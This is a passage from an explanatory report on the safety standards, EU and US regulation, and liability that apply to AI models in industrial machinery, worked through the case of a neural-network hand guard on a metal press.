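*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by CISA and four other US departments and agencies, covers security in general. Under zero trust, nobody gets access just because they are inside the network. The owner should therefore authorise, limit and monitor the access of any supplier that wants to adjust or retrain a model remotely. The guide also recommends separating control systems from safety systems, and making a full backup immediately before and after any configuration change. It treats emergency access as essential, because locking an operator out during an alarm would be dangerous.

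### What the standards leave open

Three established standards cover much of the equipment around a model but little of the model itself.

| Standard | Main users | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Makers of safety equipment | Failure limits and development methods for safety functions | An accepted way to show that a neural network meets them |
| IEC 62443 | Plant owners, integrators and product suppliers, with separate parts for each | Cyber security of industrial control systems | Whether a model that nobody has tampered with gives the right output |
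| ISO 10218:2025 | Robot makers (part 1) and integrators (part 2) | Safety of industrial robots and the cells they work in | How to show that a learned model detects people reliably enough |

A contract that requires only compliance with these standards therefore doesn't settle the most important facts about a model. The buyer should also specify the model's operating conditions, the share of dangerous events it may miss, and the tests that will show it meets these requirements.

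ISO and IEC are writing a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that should fill part of the gap. DIN, the German standards body, says on its project page *Artificial intelligence* that part 1 will set requirements for the same three uses of AI as TR 5469, and that engineers will have to apply it together with existing functional safety standards. Part 3 gives examples. The voting and comment period for its committee draft ended on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute. No part seems to have come out by early December.

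### EU law on machines and AI

The EU's main law for AI in machines is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. According to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the two don't overlap, so the directive applies to machines placed on the market through 19 January and the regulation applies from the next day.

Most of the duties fall on manufacturers, who must meet essential safety requirements, assess the machine and put the CE mark on it. A plant owner counts as a manufacturer if it builds a machine for its own use, but not if it buys a finished one. A model supplier can also count as a manufacturer, because software is a safety component if it performs a safety function, is sold separately and meets the rest of the definition. Owners' everyday duties come from other laws, such as national rules that require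 employers to provide suitable equipment and keep it safe.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, would have added a second set of requirements for machines. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed this by moving machinery to a part of the act where only a few provisions apply directly. The omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks. The European Commission must now add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, covering risk management, training data, logs, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

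Pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, both common in process plants, didn't move. The AI Act's own requirements will apply directly to high-risk AI in those products.

| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report exploited vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules, for products that go on the market after this date |
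| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act's high-risk rules for certain uses, including safety components in water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act's high-risk rules for products such as pressure equipment, and the matching requirements for machinery |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers almost any product with software or a network connection, including gateways and PLCs. Makers have to design them securely and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. The Machinery Regulation has similar security requirements. According to the testing company Nemko Digital, IEC 62443 and a European standard still in development will guide compliance with them. Plant owners have few duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, but it should help them get patches.

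Most of the models in the earlier examples would not count as high-risk. An AI system in a machine is high-risk only if the law requires an outside body to assess the product and the system is either a safety component or the machine itself. The European Union also excluded AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation and quality control. That exclusion clearly covers the cap inspection camera. But AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, whatever its main purpose. A model that guides the robot arm is therefore a harder case, because it exists to stack boxes but a wrong movement could kill someone. The text doesn't specify whether to take the fence into account.

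### An AI guard on a press

Suppose a company makes metal presses that workers load by hand. On a new model for 2027, it replaces the light curtain with a camera and a neural network that stop the press when a hand comes too close. The network doesn't learn after sale.

The company first has to find the press's category in Annex I of the regulation, which lists higher-risk products. Part A includes safety components and built-in safety systems that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". For these, a notified body (an independent testing organisation) must be involved, according to draft minutes from the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission. But the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the term might cover only models that keep learning after deployment, or also the far more common ones that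 stay fixed after training.

Hand-loaded metal presses like this one are in Part B, where makers can assess their own products only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. These are European standards that the Commission has cited in support of a law. They are voluntary, but a product that meets them gets a presumption of conformity (Intertek, 2026). According to EUROGIP, no harmonised machinery standard for AI is available yet, so the company will almost certainly need a notified body on either reading.

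If the camera system is built into the press and falls under Part A, that assessment covers only the camera system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). The notified body then has to decide how much evidence is enough, because the regulation doesn't set a number. By the rule of three, 3,000 varied test approaches without a miss would support a miss rate of at most one in 1,000. For self-evolving control systems, the regulation requires that the machine stay within its defined task and movement space, that people can always correct it, and that records of its safety decisions remain available for a year.

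If the company instead keeps the light curtain and adds the camera as an extra, it may still need the assessment. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery advises that an additional guard must meet all the requirements for guards, even on a machine that was already safe without it. In its example, a user who trusts an extra interlock might not switch off the power. The same reasoning would apply to a worker who trusts the camera.

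The new requirements for high-risk AI will also apply from August 2028. The AI Act lets existing designs stay on sale without meeting its high-risk rules unless those designs change significantly, but it is unclear whether the separate machinery requirements will include the same exception.

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties, which could include a customer who retrains the network on pictures of its own parts. The definition is narrow. The manufacturer must not have planned the change, the change must create a hazard or increase a risk, and it must require either extra guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. A retrained network that misses more hands increases the risk, but the customer could argue that it doesn't require an extra guard. The Commission's guide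 to the regulation may settle this. *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, from the construction equipment industry's CECE, lists substantial modification among the topics the guide's drafters are working on. The guide was due in the last quarter of 2026, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions.

### US process-safety rules

The United States has no general equivalent of the EU's assessment of machines before sale. The workplace safety agency, OSHA, mostly regulates the employers who use the machines. Its process safety management standard applies to plants that hold certain hazardous chemicals above set quantities, so it would cover many refineries but not the syrup tank. The Environmental Protection Agency has a parallel programme to protect people outside the plant.

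The OSHA standard doesn't mention AI, but several of its requirements apply to a plant that uses AI. The employer has to analyse the hazards of the process, follow a formal procedure for managing changes, and check safety before starting up modified equipment. Like-for-like replacements are exempt from the change procedure, but a retrained model is unlikely to qualify. The employer also has to update the hazard analysis at least every five years. A model retrained monthly would go through 60 versions in that time, so the review can't replace a check of each version.

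### Who answers when everyone contributed

Suppose the press manufacturer's neural network often misses hands in black gloves, the integrator set the stop zone five centimetres too small, and the plant owner switched to black gloves without asking anyone. A worker then loses two fingers. Any of the three companies could have prevented the accident.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. The worker has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was negligent. If technical complexity makes this proof excessively difficult, a court can presume either point when it is likely. The press maker and the supplier of the defective model can each be liable for the full amount. So can the integrator if it counts as a manufacturer, for example because it substantially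 modified the press. Otherwise, the worker would normally have to show that the integrator was at fault.

If the damages are €400,000, the worker can claim the full amount from the model supplier, which can then try to recover part of it from the other liable parties. If the integrator is bankrupt, the supplier may have to pay the integrator's share as well. A clause in the supplier's contract with the press maker can't reduce what the worker receives.

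The plant owner is responsible as the employer. In many countries, injured workers receive compensation from compulsory insurance and can sue their employer only in limited circumstances, but the authorities can still prosecute the employer for unsafe equipment. Most US states similarly limit such lawsuits, so injured workers there often sue the machine's maker instead.

The directive doesn't cover lost production. If the accident stops the plant for a week at a cost of €500,000 and the contract caps the supplier's liability at the €20,000 annual fee, the owner may have to bear the other €480,000. Owners should therefore negotiate that cap before giving the model any control over the plant.

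CISA and its partners recommend defining roles clearly in advance to avoid confusion over liability. For the press, the contracts could make the supplier responsible for the detection rate with listed gloves and lighting, the integrator for the stop zone, and the owner for any later change to either. Logs of the model's version and settings would help to show who broke the agreement. Compliance with an old standard may not be enough to protect the press maker. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to also consider the current state of science and technology in their risk assessments until harmonised standards are available.

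### Are the rules too loose or too strict?

The best argument that the rules are too loose concerns models outside the safety system. A setpoint model can make a safety trip necessary far more often, but if it is meant to save steam, probably no outside body will examine it before use. The EU's new definition also depends heavily on the provider's declared purpose. A supplier could describe a camera that workers rely on for protection as "operator assistance", and an authority might challenge that only after an accident. For over 18 months after January 2027, the new regulation will apply to machines without its detailed requirements for high-risk AI.

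Manufacturers mainly complain that nobody has explained the requirements they must follow. In the *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), industry representatives warned that people might interpret and apply the new provisions differently. CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked to delay the cybersecurity provisions until December 2027 so that companies wouldn't have to go through compliance twice. The July amendment left the January 2027 date unchanged.

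The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) expects that the broader definition of high-risk machinery may raise the cost of outside assessments. This would affect small makers most, because they spread the cost over fewer machines. A €100,000 assessment adds €50 to the price of each press if a company sells 2,000 of them, but €5,000 if it sells 20. Some makers might then leave out a camera that would have prevented injuries. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) offers some relief by allowing member states to set up schemes for testing high-risk AI in machinery under real conditions.

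Little data exists to settle the argument. According to CECE, participants in the expert group's April 2026 meeting noted that EU-wide accident data is limited in how well it can separate design faults from misuse. On the available evidence, closer checks are easiest to justify for models that can raise the demand on a safety function, and the complaint about excessive burden is strongest for updates. A maker that must return to a notified body after every retraining has a reason to leave a known weakness uncorrected.

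Under US medical device law, the Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes to an AI device along with the device itself, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. A notified body could do something similar for the press by approving in advance a maximum miss rate on a fixed set of test images.
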